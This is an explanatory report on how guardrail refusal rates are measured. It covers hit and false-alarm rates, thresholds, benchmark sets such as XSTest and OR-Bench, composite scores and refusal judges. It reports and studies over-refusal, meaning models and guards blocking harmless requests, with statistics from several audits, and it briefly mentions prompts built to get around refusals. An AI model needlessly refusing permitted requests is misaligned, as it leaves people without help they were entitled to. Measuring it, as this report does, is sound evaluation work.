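# Refusal rate as a measure of guardrail behaviour

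## What is a guardrail, and what does a refusal rate count?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can produce an answer to almost anything a user types, but the companies that offer them do not want every answer to reach the user. Instructions for building a weapon are the usual example, but a bank might also want its chatbot to avoid medical questions. A guardrail is any component that can stop or replace a model's answer for safety or policy reasons. When it does, the user typically gets a short apology, and the event counts as a refusal. A refusal rate is the share of a set of prompts (the messages users send) that are refused.

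*SoK*, a survey of the field by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), gives a more formal definition. A guardrail assesses the prompt, the model's answer or the model's internal state, and returns either "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the user receives a stock reply such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that" instead of the answer. The survey uses "guardrail" only for components outside the model. This report also uses it for a model's own trained habit of refusing, because a user who receives a refusal usually cannot tell where it came from. The guarded model is the model that answers users, and the pipeline is the guarded model together with any components around it.

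### Kinds of guardrail

In the simplest arrangement, developers train the model itself to decline certain requests, with no separate component. OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that its main reasoning models now learn its safety policies directly and reason about them before answering. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that training alone does not work well against users who try to get around it, which is why they add a second system that monitors requests.

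That second system is often a guard model, a separate model or classifier that labels a prompt or an answer as allowed or not allowed. OpenAI explains that people build the traditional kind by collecting thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, labeling them under a written policy, and training a classifier on the labels. The classifier is never given the policy, so it infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common.

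A guard on the prompt can refuse before the guarded model starts work, while a guard on the answer must score it either once it is complete or as it is generated. *Exstill* (2026), in an overview of how the large developers screen traffic, describes an Anthropic classifier that scores the answer as it is generated and halts it once the score crosses a set level. Some answers look harmless on their own but harmful next to the question, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, moved to a classifier that judges the two together.

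A probe is a much smaller classifier, trained on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes at every layer as it processes text. The simplest version multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages them over the whole prompt into a single score. The guarded model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The best probes of Kramár and colleagues performed about as well as classifiers built on full Gemini models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has put probes into its public Gemini products to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. But probes can be brittle. A plain averaging probe missed about 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts full of code. Better probe designs removed most of that gap.

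The last kind of guardrail takes a written policy as input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of openly downloadable models from October 2025, receives a policy and some content, and returns a conclusion about the content along with its reasoning. In the software wrapper that Mozilla.ai documents on its page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the model's standing instructions and the reply ends in VIOLATION or SAFE. A developer can change the rule by rewriting the text, without retraining the model. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the models, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and reasoning through a policy takes a lot of time and computing power. On an internal test that gave credit only when a model applied all of several policies correctly to the same text, the larger version scored 46.3% and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking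 scored 43.2%.

Products usually combine several guardrails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes those for cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5.1. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier, and the two results together determine whether the request is blocked. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then takes over the blocked request.

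Stacking affects the count because a flagged message may still be answered. In one two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second, and most of those users presumably got their answers as normal. Likewise, a VIOLATION label from gpt-oss-safeguard blocks nothing unless the developer writes code that acts on it. Some monitoring falls outside the definition of a guardrail because it happens after the user already has the answer. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation just after it has replied. On Claude Fable 5, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures resemble a guardrail's two scores, but they count flags on answers already delivered.

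### Two sets of prompts, two rates

OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a "Reject Rate", the number of rejected queries divided by the total number of queries. This rate is nearly impossible to interpret when some of the prompts should be refused and others should be answered. A guardrail that refuses 40% of them may be perfect or dreadful, depending on which 40% it refuses.

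So testers sort the prompts beforehand. The target set holds prompts that a guardrail ought to refuse under the policy, and the non-target set holds prompts that it ought to let through. Each set gets its own rate:

Target refusal rate (H) = refused target prompts ÷ all target prompts

Non-target refusal rate (FA) = refused non-target prompts ÷ all non-target prompts

H stands for hit rate and FA for false-alarm rate. Suppose a tester runs 200 target prompts and 250 non-target prompts through a guardrail, with these invented results:

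| | Target prompts | Non-target prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 170 (hits) | 20 (false alarms) |
| Answered | 30 (misses) | 230 (correctly answered) |
| Total | 200 | 250 |

Here H is 170/200, or 85%, and FA is 20/250, or 8%. The reject rate over all prompts is 190/450, or about 42%. Another guardrail that refused 100 of the target prompts and 90 of the non-target ones would have the same reject rate, but its H would be only 50% and its FA would be 36%.

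Each rate has its own denominator, so doubling the number of harmless prompts in the test does not change H, and it does not change FA if the new prompts resemble the old ones. It does change the share of refusals that are justified, which is 170 out of 190 in the table. If the same guardrail received 100,000 real prompts, of which only 100 were target prompts, it would refuse 85 of those and 7,992 of the other 99,900. About 99 in every 100 refusals would then be of legitimate requests. An FA of 8% looks tolerable in a test but would be ruinous in a product, which is why developers care about tenths and hundredths of a percent.

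Papers use different names for these rates. H is also called recall or true positive rate, and many papers report its complement, the miss rate or false negative rate. FA is also called false positive rate, false refusal or over-refusal. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) uses "refusal rate" for both H and FA, so a reader has to check whether a number comes from harmful prompts, where higher is better, or harmless ones, where lower is better.

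Neither rate means much without the other. Rob Geada of Red Hat, the software company, illustrates this in *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) with a "perfect" guardrail whose only instruction is to return "BLOCK" whatever the prompt. It scores 100% on a test made up only of risky prompts. In the example above, it would refuse all 200 target prompts and all 250 non-target ones, so H and FA would both be 100% and the product would be useless. A guardrail that never refuses would get an FA of 0% just as easily. One that ignores the prompt and refuses at random 90% of the time would average 90% on both rates. An H of 90% is therefore evidence that a guardrail can tell the two kinds of prompt apart only if its FA is lower.

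In practice, neither rate can substitute for the other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. Refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and Airavata, the model with the highest rate, still complied with 11.70% of harmful prompts. Guard models also differ widely. Among the 18 that *TRACE* (2026) compares, the ShieldGemma series and LlamaGuard-2 had far higher false positive rates than false negative rates, while others let much of the unsafe content through.

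### What a threshold does

Most classifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a yes. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter that gives an email a score of 0.75, meaning a 75% likelihood of spam. The email goes to the spam folder only if 0.75 is above the chosen threshold. A guard or a probe works the same way, except that a score above the threshold leads to a refusal.

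Say the table above came from a guard with its threshold at 0.5. Moving the threshold, with the same guard and the same prompts, might give:

| Threshold | Target prompts refused | H | Non-target prompts refused | FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 130 of 200 | 65% | 5 of 250 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 170 of 200 | 85% | 20 of 250 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 190 of 200 | 95% | 75 of 250 | 30% |

Lowering the threshold can only add refusals. When it drops from 0.5 to 0.2, the guard still refuses every prompt that scores above 0.5, and it now also refuses those that score between 0.2 and 0.5. That band contains both target prompts and harmless ones, so the refusal rate rises for both. If it contained only one kind, the rate for the other would stay the same. In this invented case, the guard refuses 20 more target prompts and 55 more harmless ones.

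The rule applies to a single guard whose threshold changes. Models also differ in how well they separate the two kinds of prompt, which signal detection theory measures separately from the threshold. The rule is therefore consistent with the audit of 21 models, where the two error rates were barely correlated.

There is no special reason to set the threshold at 0.5. Google notes that 0.5 works badly when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, or when the thing to catch is very rare, and both are true of guardrails. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted average of errors, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks, and 2 on false alarms over harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Other weights would have given the same probe a different pair of rates.

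For some of their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues instead set the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Neither this 0.1% nor the 0.05% refusal rate they report for their final system on live traffic is strictly an FA, because nobody had first removed the conversations that deserved a refusal. But when nearly all the traffic is harmless, the FA can be at most slightly higher than the refusal rate.

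Some guardrails have no adjustable numeric threshold. When a model refuses by itself, its training has set how readily it refuses. A guard that reads a policy gives a verdict directly, so much of its strictness depends on how the policy is worded. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) warns that teams who struggle to write precise rules can end up with gaps in protection or overly broad filtering.

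The two rates can still rise together. Anthropic tested four Claude models with and without the standing instructions that its claude.ai site adds to every conversation. For all four, the instructions raised both the share of harmful requests handled harmlessly and the share of benign requests refused. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 96.67% to 99.20% on the harmful set and from 0.59% to 1.54% on the benign one. The harmful-set figure also counts safe answers that are not refusals, so it is related to H but not the same measure. Both rates can also rise from one model to the next. On cybersecurity test cases, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also over-refused more.

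### Who uses the rates

Developers use these rates to choose between versions of their own systems, including checkpoints (states of a model saved during training). Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error. After release, the non-target rate tends to get the attention because paying customers notice it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. A drop in blocks alone doesn't show whether the guardrail got better at telling requests apart or merely became more permissive, so one also needs H from before and after the change. According to *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), the rates also directly inform model cards (the documents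 developers publish about a model) and safety policy documentation.

Researchers use the rates to compare methods. Wang and colleagues object that much of this work measures only how well a guardrail stops attacks. Their own comparison adds the false positive rate on benign queries, along with delay and memory use.

Deployers, the firms that build a product on someone else's model, use refusal rates to decide which guardrail to install. Geada's tutorial for Red Hat compares hand-written text patterns with a small trained classifier, based on the language model DeBERTa, for refusing prompts that try to override a model's instructions. The patterns refused 16.5% of the target prompts and about 3.3% of the non-target ones. The classifier refused 82.3% and about 2.3%. The classifier did better on both measures but was slower, with a median delay of 45 milliseconds per decision against 14. The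 rates on non-target prompts differ by only about one percentage point, so a buyer who compared only those would miss the much larger difference on target prompts.

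## Which prompts go into the two sets, and how are the two rates combined?

A refusal rate is an average over a list of prompts that the tester chooses. The same guardrail will get a low FA if the harmless prompts are about gardening and probably a much higher one if they are about poisons. Anyone who combines the two rates into a single score also has to decide how much a missed target prompt matters compared with a needless refusal. Either choice can change which of two guardrails scores better.

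### How testers build the sets

The oldest method is to write the prompts by hand. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless question can resemble a harmful one. One type uses words with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others set the violence in a video game, ask for the definition of a crime, or request private details about fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues then changed as few words as possible to get 200 clearly unsafe prompts, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". The unsafe prompts serve mainly to catch models that comply with everything. They are not a full test of safety, as Röttger and colleagues point out, so a high H on them is weak evidence about other kinds of harm.

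The mix of prompt types greatly affects the refusal rate in a set this small. In 2023, GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts, or 6.4%, and 13 of those 16 were about the private details of fictional characters. Without that one type, its rate would have been 3 in 225, or 1.3%.

Writing prompts by hand is slow, and random samples of ordinary prompts produce very few refusals, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) generated its prompts automatically. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and rewrote each one into five prompts that sound risky but are meant to be harmless. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe, and about 80,000 passed. A separate set of 600 toxic prompts provides the prompts that models should refuse.

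Most papers that cite an OR-Bench figure for a strong model use its hard subset, and those that don't should say so. The subset holds about 1,000 safe prompts that at least three leading models of the time refused. Selecting prompts this way raises FA by design and makes the result depend on which models were used for the selection. The largest Llama 2 model refused slightly less often than the two smaller ones on the full set, but more often on the hard subset. Cui and colleagues suspect that how they built the subset caused this reversal.

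To build the target set for *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. Several of the researchers then wrote harmful requests, using the summary as a guide. The set has 510 requests, 110 of which come with an image, and covers seven kinds of harm. Of the 400 text requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material, so a guard built only against dangerous content could refuse all the others and still get an H of 75%. That score is meaningless unless the guard's policy covers copyright. HarmBench has no harmless prompts, so testers have to measure FA on another set. *FORTRESS* (2025), a test of risks to national security and public safety, avoids this by pairing every harmful prompt with a benign version on the same subject.

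Testers can also take prompts from real use. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations for a ranking of AI agents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*首份AI智能体安全榜出炉*, 2026). The 15 ranked models complied with requests about scams in 18.9% of runs and with requests about cyberattacks in 11.6%. A target set with a larger share of scams would have raised the models' average compliance rate.

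Prompt sets can also become saturated, meaning that scores cluster near the top and the prompts no longer separate models well. Stanford AIMS Lab, which catalogues benchmarks, marks both *XSTest* and *HarmBench* as saturated. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, dropped another moderation test, WildGuardTest, from one of its indexes for the same reason. The same set can also give different measurements depending on how it is used. The HELM Safety leaderboard sends the HarmBench requests to models unchanged, while the original evaluation wraps them in attack methods, and the two use different refusal judges.

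### Lookalikes and ordinary prompts

It helps to divide harmless prompts into lookalikes, which resemble target prompts, and ordinary ones. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, guard models trained on text that a language model generated from written rules, show how far apart the two can be. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested one version, built to stop help with chemical weapons, on four collections of prompts:

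| Prompts | Refusals due to the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38 percentage points more than without them |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 1.50% |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that the guarded model refused by itself |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science exam | 26.05% |

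The highest figure is almost 70 times the lowest, for the same classifiers. Sharma and colleagues think the GPQA questions were too hard for the classifiers to judge, and larger classifiers did generally refuse fewer of them. They had also planned for such a gap when they set the thresholds, allowing at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations but up to 5 on OR-Bench.

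The FA for all harmless traffic is a weighted average of the two kinds. If lookalikes make up a share s of the traffic, then:

FA = s × FA on lookalikes + (1 − s) × FA on ordinary prompts

Suppose a guard refuses 5% of lookalikes and 0.01% of ordinary prompts, and 1% of harmless traffic is lookalikes. Its FA on that traffic is 0.05% + 0.0099%, or about 0.06%. A tester who used only lookalikes could truthfully report 5%, and one who sampled all harmless traffic could truthfully report 0.06%.

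This is the main reason the production figures for the Constitutional Classifiers look so small. The January 2025 figure, the 0.38 percentage points in the table, amounts to about 19 conversations out of 5,000. An earlier prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, because its developers cared much more about stopping attacks than about avoiding refusals. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that a newer system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over one month. They measured this in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier runs on live traffic but its verdicts don't affect users.

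Neither number is comparable to an FA of, say, 5% on XSTest. Every safe XSTest prompt resembles an unsafe one, while most live traffic has nothing to do with weapons. The 5% would count every refusal by the model under test, whereas the 0.38 leaves out whatever Claude already refused without the classifiers. The policies also differ in scope, since XSTest includes questions about discrimination and privacy, which a chemical weapons classifier isn't meant to block. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to a broader set of rules on weapons of mass destruction, the rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times the figure for chemical weapons alone.

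The two production figures are also hard to compare with each other. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, but both figures cover all sampled traffic, not just harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues also ran a version of the older design with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and that version refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The newer system's rate is about a third lower than that. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from where the developers set the thresholds and which rules the classifiers enforced. The newer system did, however, need far less compute to run, and testers found fewer serious weaknesses in it.

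### Why most refusals can be wrong at an FA of 0.05%

An FA of 0.05% means one needless refusal in every 2,000 harmless requests. Whether that is good depends partly on how rare target requests are, which is known as the base rate. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is a target and that a guardrail has an H of 95% and an FA of 0.05%. Out of a million requests:

| | Requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|
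| Target | 100 | 95 |
| Non-target | 999,900 | about 500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 595 |

Only 95 of the 595 refusals are correct, or about 16%. The general formula, with p for the share of requests that are targets, is:

Share of refusals that are correct = p × H ÷ (p × H + (1 − p) × FA)

Raising H would hardly help here. Even if the guardrail caught all 100 target requests, the share of refusals that are correct would rise only to about 17%. To make half the refusals correct, the developer would have to cut FA to roughly 0.0095%, a fifth of its current value. If target requests were ten times as common, about 66% of refusals would be correct with no change to the guardrail.

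A guardrail isn't necessarily bad if only a small share of its refusals are correct. If it is meant to block requests for help with a chemical weapon, a developer might reasonably accept five needless refusals for every correct one.

### Turning two rates into one score

A ranking needs one number per guardrail, and there are several ways to get one. The simplest is a weighted mean of H and the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail answers, which is 1 − FA:

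Score = w × H + (1 − w) × (1 − FA)

When w is 0.5, this is balanced accuracy, and a guardrail that refuses everything or refuses nothing scores 50%. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all prompts handled correctly, is the same formula with w equal to the share of target prompts in the test. In the traffic example above, w would be 0.0001, and a guardrail that never refused would have an accuracy of 99.99%.

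F1 is common in papers on guard models. It is the harmonic mean of H and precision, the share of refusals that are correct, and it works out as:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The F1 formula leaves out correctly answered prompts. F1 therefore rewards refusing target prompts, and it changes with the sizes of the two sets even when both rates stay the same. On a test with the same set sizes as XSTest, a guardrail that refuses everything gets an F1 of 62%, which could be mistaken for the score of a mediocre guardrail that does distinguish between the two sets.

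HiveTrace, which runs a leaderboard for guardrails, uses the harmonic mean of H and 1 − FA instead. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a guardrail that refuses everything gets zero. HiveTrace also takes a harmonic mean across related datasets, so a good result on an easy set doesn't hide a bad one on a hard set.

In a hypothetical example, a strict guardrail A has an H of 98% and an FA of 20%, while a more permissive guardrail B has an H of 90% and an FA of 6%.

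| Score | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 89.0% | 92.0% | B |
| Weighted mean, w = 0.75 | 93.5% | 91.0% | A |
| Harmonic mean of H and 1 − FA | 88.1% | 92.0% | B |
| F1, 200 target and 250 non-target prompts | 87.9% | 91.1% | B |
| F1, 200 target and 50 non-target prompts | 96.6% | 94.0% | A |

The guardrails don't change from row to row. A has the higher weighted mean when w is above about 0.64, and B does when w is below that. The last two rows differ only in how many harmless prompts the tester included, so F1 also weights the two rates implicitly, through the sizes of the sets.

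Choosing a weight implies a judgement about how much harm a missed target does compared with a needless refusal. At w = 0.75, one percentage point of H is worth three points of FA, but a point of H covers far fewer requests than a point of FA when targets are rare. If 1 request in 10,000 is a target, a weight of 0.75 minimises total harm only if one missed target does as much harm as about 30,000 needless refusals (3 × 9,999). That ratio may be right for nerve agents, but it is hard to defend for insults. The calculation also needs the FA for real traffic, because the rate on a set of lookalikes would make needless refusals seem much more common than they are.

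### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched a prominent composite measure, the Safety Index, on December 1, 2026. It covers 56 models and combines five evaluations, according to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026). Four are versions of the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own and tests whether models still refuse when prompts use common techniques for getting around refusals.

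The index takes a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis justifies the extra weight by the kind of harm the index covers. The first version includes only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, in areas such as child safety, self-harm, offensive hacking and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement. It also leaves out data privacy, where the right response depends heavily on context.

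Leaving contested requests out of the target set makes the extra weight on refusals easier to accept, and it should reduce arguments about which prompts belong there. But the score then doesn't measure how a model handles contested requests, so a bank that wants its chatbot to avoid medical advice would learn little from it. The harmless requests also resemble the harmful ones, because they cover the same harm types. A model that refuses 10% of them may refuse a far smaller share of the requests an ordinary user sends.

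Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever guards those services include. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers, to simulate a motivated person who could leave the guard out. That choice makes sense for this purpose, but it means the index compares whole pipelines from some developers with bare models from others. A company that plans to run an open-weight model behind a guard would need to test that combination itself, because the guard could raise both rates above those used in the index score.

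The choice of weights can also change how real models rank. *FORTRESS* gives each model a risk score and an over-refusal score, both out of 100, with lower being better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 14.09 and 21.8, and OpenAI's o1 got 21.69 and 5.2. Subtracting each score from 100 and averaging the results gives an illustrative composite, although the risk score is not a refusal rate. o1 leads by 86.6 to 82.1 with equal weights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads by 84.0 to 82.4 when risk gets three quarters of the weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 66.29 and 1.4, would overtake Claude only if the weight on risk were below about 0.28.

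Scale AI's FORTRESS leaderboard reports the two scores separately. It ranks models by risk alone and prints the over-refusal score in parentheses. A model that refused everything could therefore come first, but readers can see both scores and weight them differently.

### When people disagree about the label

All these scores assume that the tester has put each prompt in the right set. Berlin and Swanda (2026) write in the introduction to *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that small differences in how a category is defined can change flag rates by a factor of ten. Both work at Cisco, which sells guardrails. They don't measure this effect, but a hypothetical example shows how it could happen. If a strict definition of harassment flags 5 conversations in 1,000, and a looser one flags those 5 and 45 others, the flag rate goes up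 tenfold even though the two definitions agree on 95.5% of conversations.

They did measure how often definitions disagree. They had GPT-5.4 label 392 HarmBench conversations under six definitions of each category, four of them from published taxonomies, and compared the results with one another and with human labels. Disagreement ranged from 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech and from 209 to 587 for non-violent crime. A guard that followed one definition of non-violent crime perfectly could therefore have more than half its labels marked wrong under another. The problem is worst for tests of a single category. A request may fall under crime in one taxonomy and copyright in another, but if it is a target prompt in both, a test of harmful requests in general would count it the same way.

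Berlin and Swanda's remedy is a much longer definition, which they call a constitution. Their harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether WildChat conversations contained harassment in 47.2 cases per 1,000 when given a one-paragraph definition, and in 1.5 per 1,000 when given the constitution. Cisco advertises a starting disagreement rate of up to 66 per 1,000 for two frontier models, but in the paper that figure is for GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model.

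People found the long document harder to apply than language models did. On non-violent crime, three human annotators failed to agree unanimously on 301 of every 1,000 HarmBench conversations, compared with 84 for three language models given the same text. Agreement between models doesn't prove that the labels are right, since models can make the same mistake. Some disputes remained even with the constitution. Most of those that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand were ambiguous, and settling them required deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The wording of a prompt can't settle that, because a shopkeeper and a thief might ask the same question about shoplifting methods.

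OR-Bench has a version of the same problem. Cui and colleagues estimate that at most about 1.8% of the prompts that passed their vote are actually harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be more than 1,400 prompts, which is more than the whole hard subset contains. Since models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, a filter that keeps what models refuse will tend to keep the mislabelled prompts. The error rate in the hard subset is therefore probably higher than 1.8%, unless a further check removed those prompts.

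The choice of voters also had an effect. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge but rejected it because it was too conservative and agreed less with the other models. The Claude models then had the highest over-refusal in the study. They may well have been too cautious, but some of the measured gap could reflect disagreement with the voting models about which prompts are safe.

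## What counts as a refusal?

Even when everyone agrees which set a prompt belongs in, testers still have to decide whether the output was a refusal. This is easy with a guard model, because a program can count its labels. It is harder when the guarded model itself refuses, because the refusal is written in prose and can range from a one-line apology to several paragraphs of advice that never answer the request. A test can produce thousands of these outputs, so testers usually leave the decision to a refusal judge, which may be a rule, a classifier or another language model. The judge's mistakes introduce errors into H and FA.

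### Three kinds of judge

The method that takes the least computation is to search for stock phrases. A program converts the output to lower case and counts it as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "i cannot", "i must decline" or "as an ai". *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) searches only the first 400 characters. The list in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) also includes remarks about the request itself, such as "your request is inappropriate".

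Checking responses against a list of refusal phrases takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. It works best on a model that always refuses in the same words. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". When they trained models on answers that explain what is wrong with each request, the openings became much more varied. A phrase list would probably miss more refusals from such a model, even if the model refused just as often.

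The result also depends on how much of the output the program reads. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares a keyword list with WildGuard, a trained classifier, on 42 modified open models. On the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), the two methods gave average refusal rates 0.5 points apart. On full answers, the keyword list counted 8.4 points more refusals, mainly because it matched phrases later in the answer. An "I can't" in the middle of a long answer may be only a caveat. The averages at 100 tokens were close partly by chance, because differences in opposite directions cancelled out. For individual models, the two rates differed by 7 points on average.

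WildGuard reads the prompt and the answer together and labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. It learned from labelled examples, so it can recognise a refusal that contains no stock phrase. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares WildGuard and phrase matching with the labels three people gave a model's answers to all 450 XSTest prompts. On the 401 answers where all three agreed, which are the easier cases, WildGuard matched them 96.3% of the time and phrase matching 90.0%. On all 450, WildGuard matched the majority label 89.5% of the time. Any two annotators agreed on only 89.7% to 95.3% of answers, so some of WildGuard's apparent errors reflect disagreement about what a refusal is.

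The most flexible judge is a general-purpose language model with a rubric. The tester writes down what counts as a refusal, often with examples, and sends this to the model along with the prompt and the answer. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), researchers adapted their human coders' codebook, added 25 examples and gave it to GPT-5.5. They compared the model's labels with human labels on 100 answers, found moderate to high agreement, and then used the model on 3,200. A rubric can also include more than two categories.

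The same rubric can give different results when a different model applies it. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) replaced its first refusal judge, o4-mini, with Gemini 3.1 Pro because o4-mini too often reported compliance where there was none. Rewording a judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judge models the same items under two instructions that differed only in phrasing. On all four tasks, the judges' verdicts changed more often between the two phrasings than between two runs of the same phrasing. Refusal detection was not one of the tasks, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

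Some testers let several judges vote. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compared a panel of three judges with the human majority on 50 answers. The panel matched the majority on 45, while WildGuard, one of its members, matched it on 48. The sample is too small to show that the panel was worse than WildGuard alone, but it gives no reason to think the panel was better.

The three kinds of judge can differ on this invented example. A user asks how to pick the lock on their own garden shed, and the model replies: "Picking a lock is best left to a locksmith. Most shed padlocks are cheap, though, and bolt cutters will get through one in seconds."

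| Judge | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | Answered | No stock phrase |
| Trained classifier | Refused | The model withholds what the user asked for |
| Language model with a rubric | Partly refused | The rubric has a category for answers that decline one thing and help with another |

The classifier's verdict is a guess, but WildGuard did classify a similar answer as a refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. A model asked how to get rid of bed bugs declined to give specific pest control advice and then offered general information. The annotators disagreed among themselves about this answer. If a model answered 100 harmless prompts in this style, its FA would be 0% by the phrase list and 100% by the classifier. With the rubric, it would depend on how the tester counted partial refusals.

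### Why "not harmful" does not mean "refused"

A guard model that checks answers for harm is a poor substitute for a refusal judge, because not every harmless answer to a target prompt is a refusal. The tested model may have misunderstood the request or given an answer too vague to be of use. It can also apologise and then give the harmful answer anyway.

Lee and colleagues compared a list of refusal phrases with Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, which labels outputs "safe" or "unsafe". They used 91,090 outputs for harmful prompts, many from models whose safety training they had deliberately damaged. The two measures disagreed on 9,653 outputs, or 10.6%. Llama Guard rated 8,917 of these safe although they contained no refusal phrase, and the other 736 unsafe although they contained one. Counting every safe output as a refusal, instead of every output with a refusal phrase, would have raised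 the overall refusal rate by 9 percentage points.

These 8,917 cases aren't necessarily errors by either Llama Guard or the phrase list. Lee and colleagues looked more closely at 535 outputs of this kind from one set of experiments. Nearly all were fluent, and two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. Asked to teach people cyberbullying, one model replied, "No, it's best to be respectful and kind when interacting with others online." Most people would call that a refusal, but it matches nothing on the list. Many of the 8,917 may therefore be refusals that the phrase list missed.

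These outputs made up 7% of all outputs from models that Lee and colleagues had damaged without any protection, and 30% from models in which they had first frozen some of the layers. Freezing the layers made the models' outputs less harmful according to Llama Guard, but the phrase-based refusal rate stayed close to zero, so anyone who looked only at that rate would have concluded that the protection did nothing.

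On harmless prompts, a harm check is no use at all as a measure of refusal. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a refusal of a harmless question is itself safe content. Llama Guard correctly labels it safe, and the over-refusal goes uncounted. They tested this on the 250 safe XSTest prompts with four versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B:

| Version of Gemma-2-9B | Over-refusal by Llama Guard 3 | Over-refusal by phrase matching |
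|---|---|---|
| Base, before any safety training | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Trained on example answers | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Trained on example answers with written-out reasoning | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.8% | 31.6% |

For the version trained on example answers, phrase matching counted 90 refusals in 250 prompts and Llama Guard counted none. Llama Guard also ranks the versions in the wrong order, with the base model over-refusing most. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the base model's result to the phrase list, which misses refusals from a model that has not yet learned the usual phrases. A simpler possibility is that Llama Guard flagged 8 of the base model's answers (3.2%) because they were unsafe, in which case they were not refusals either.

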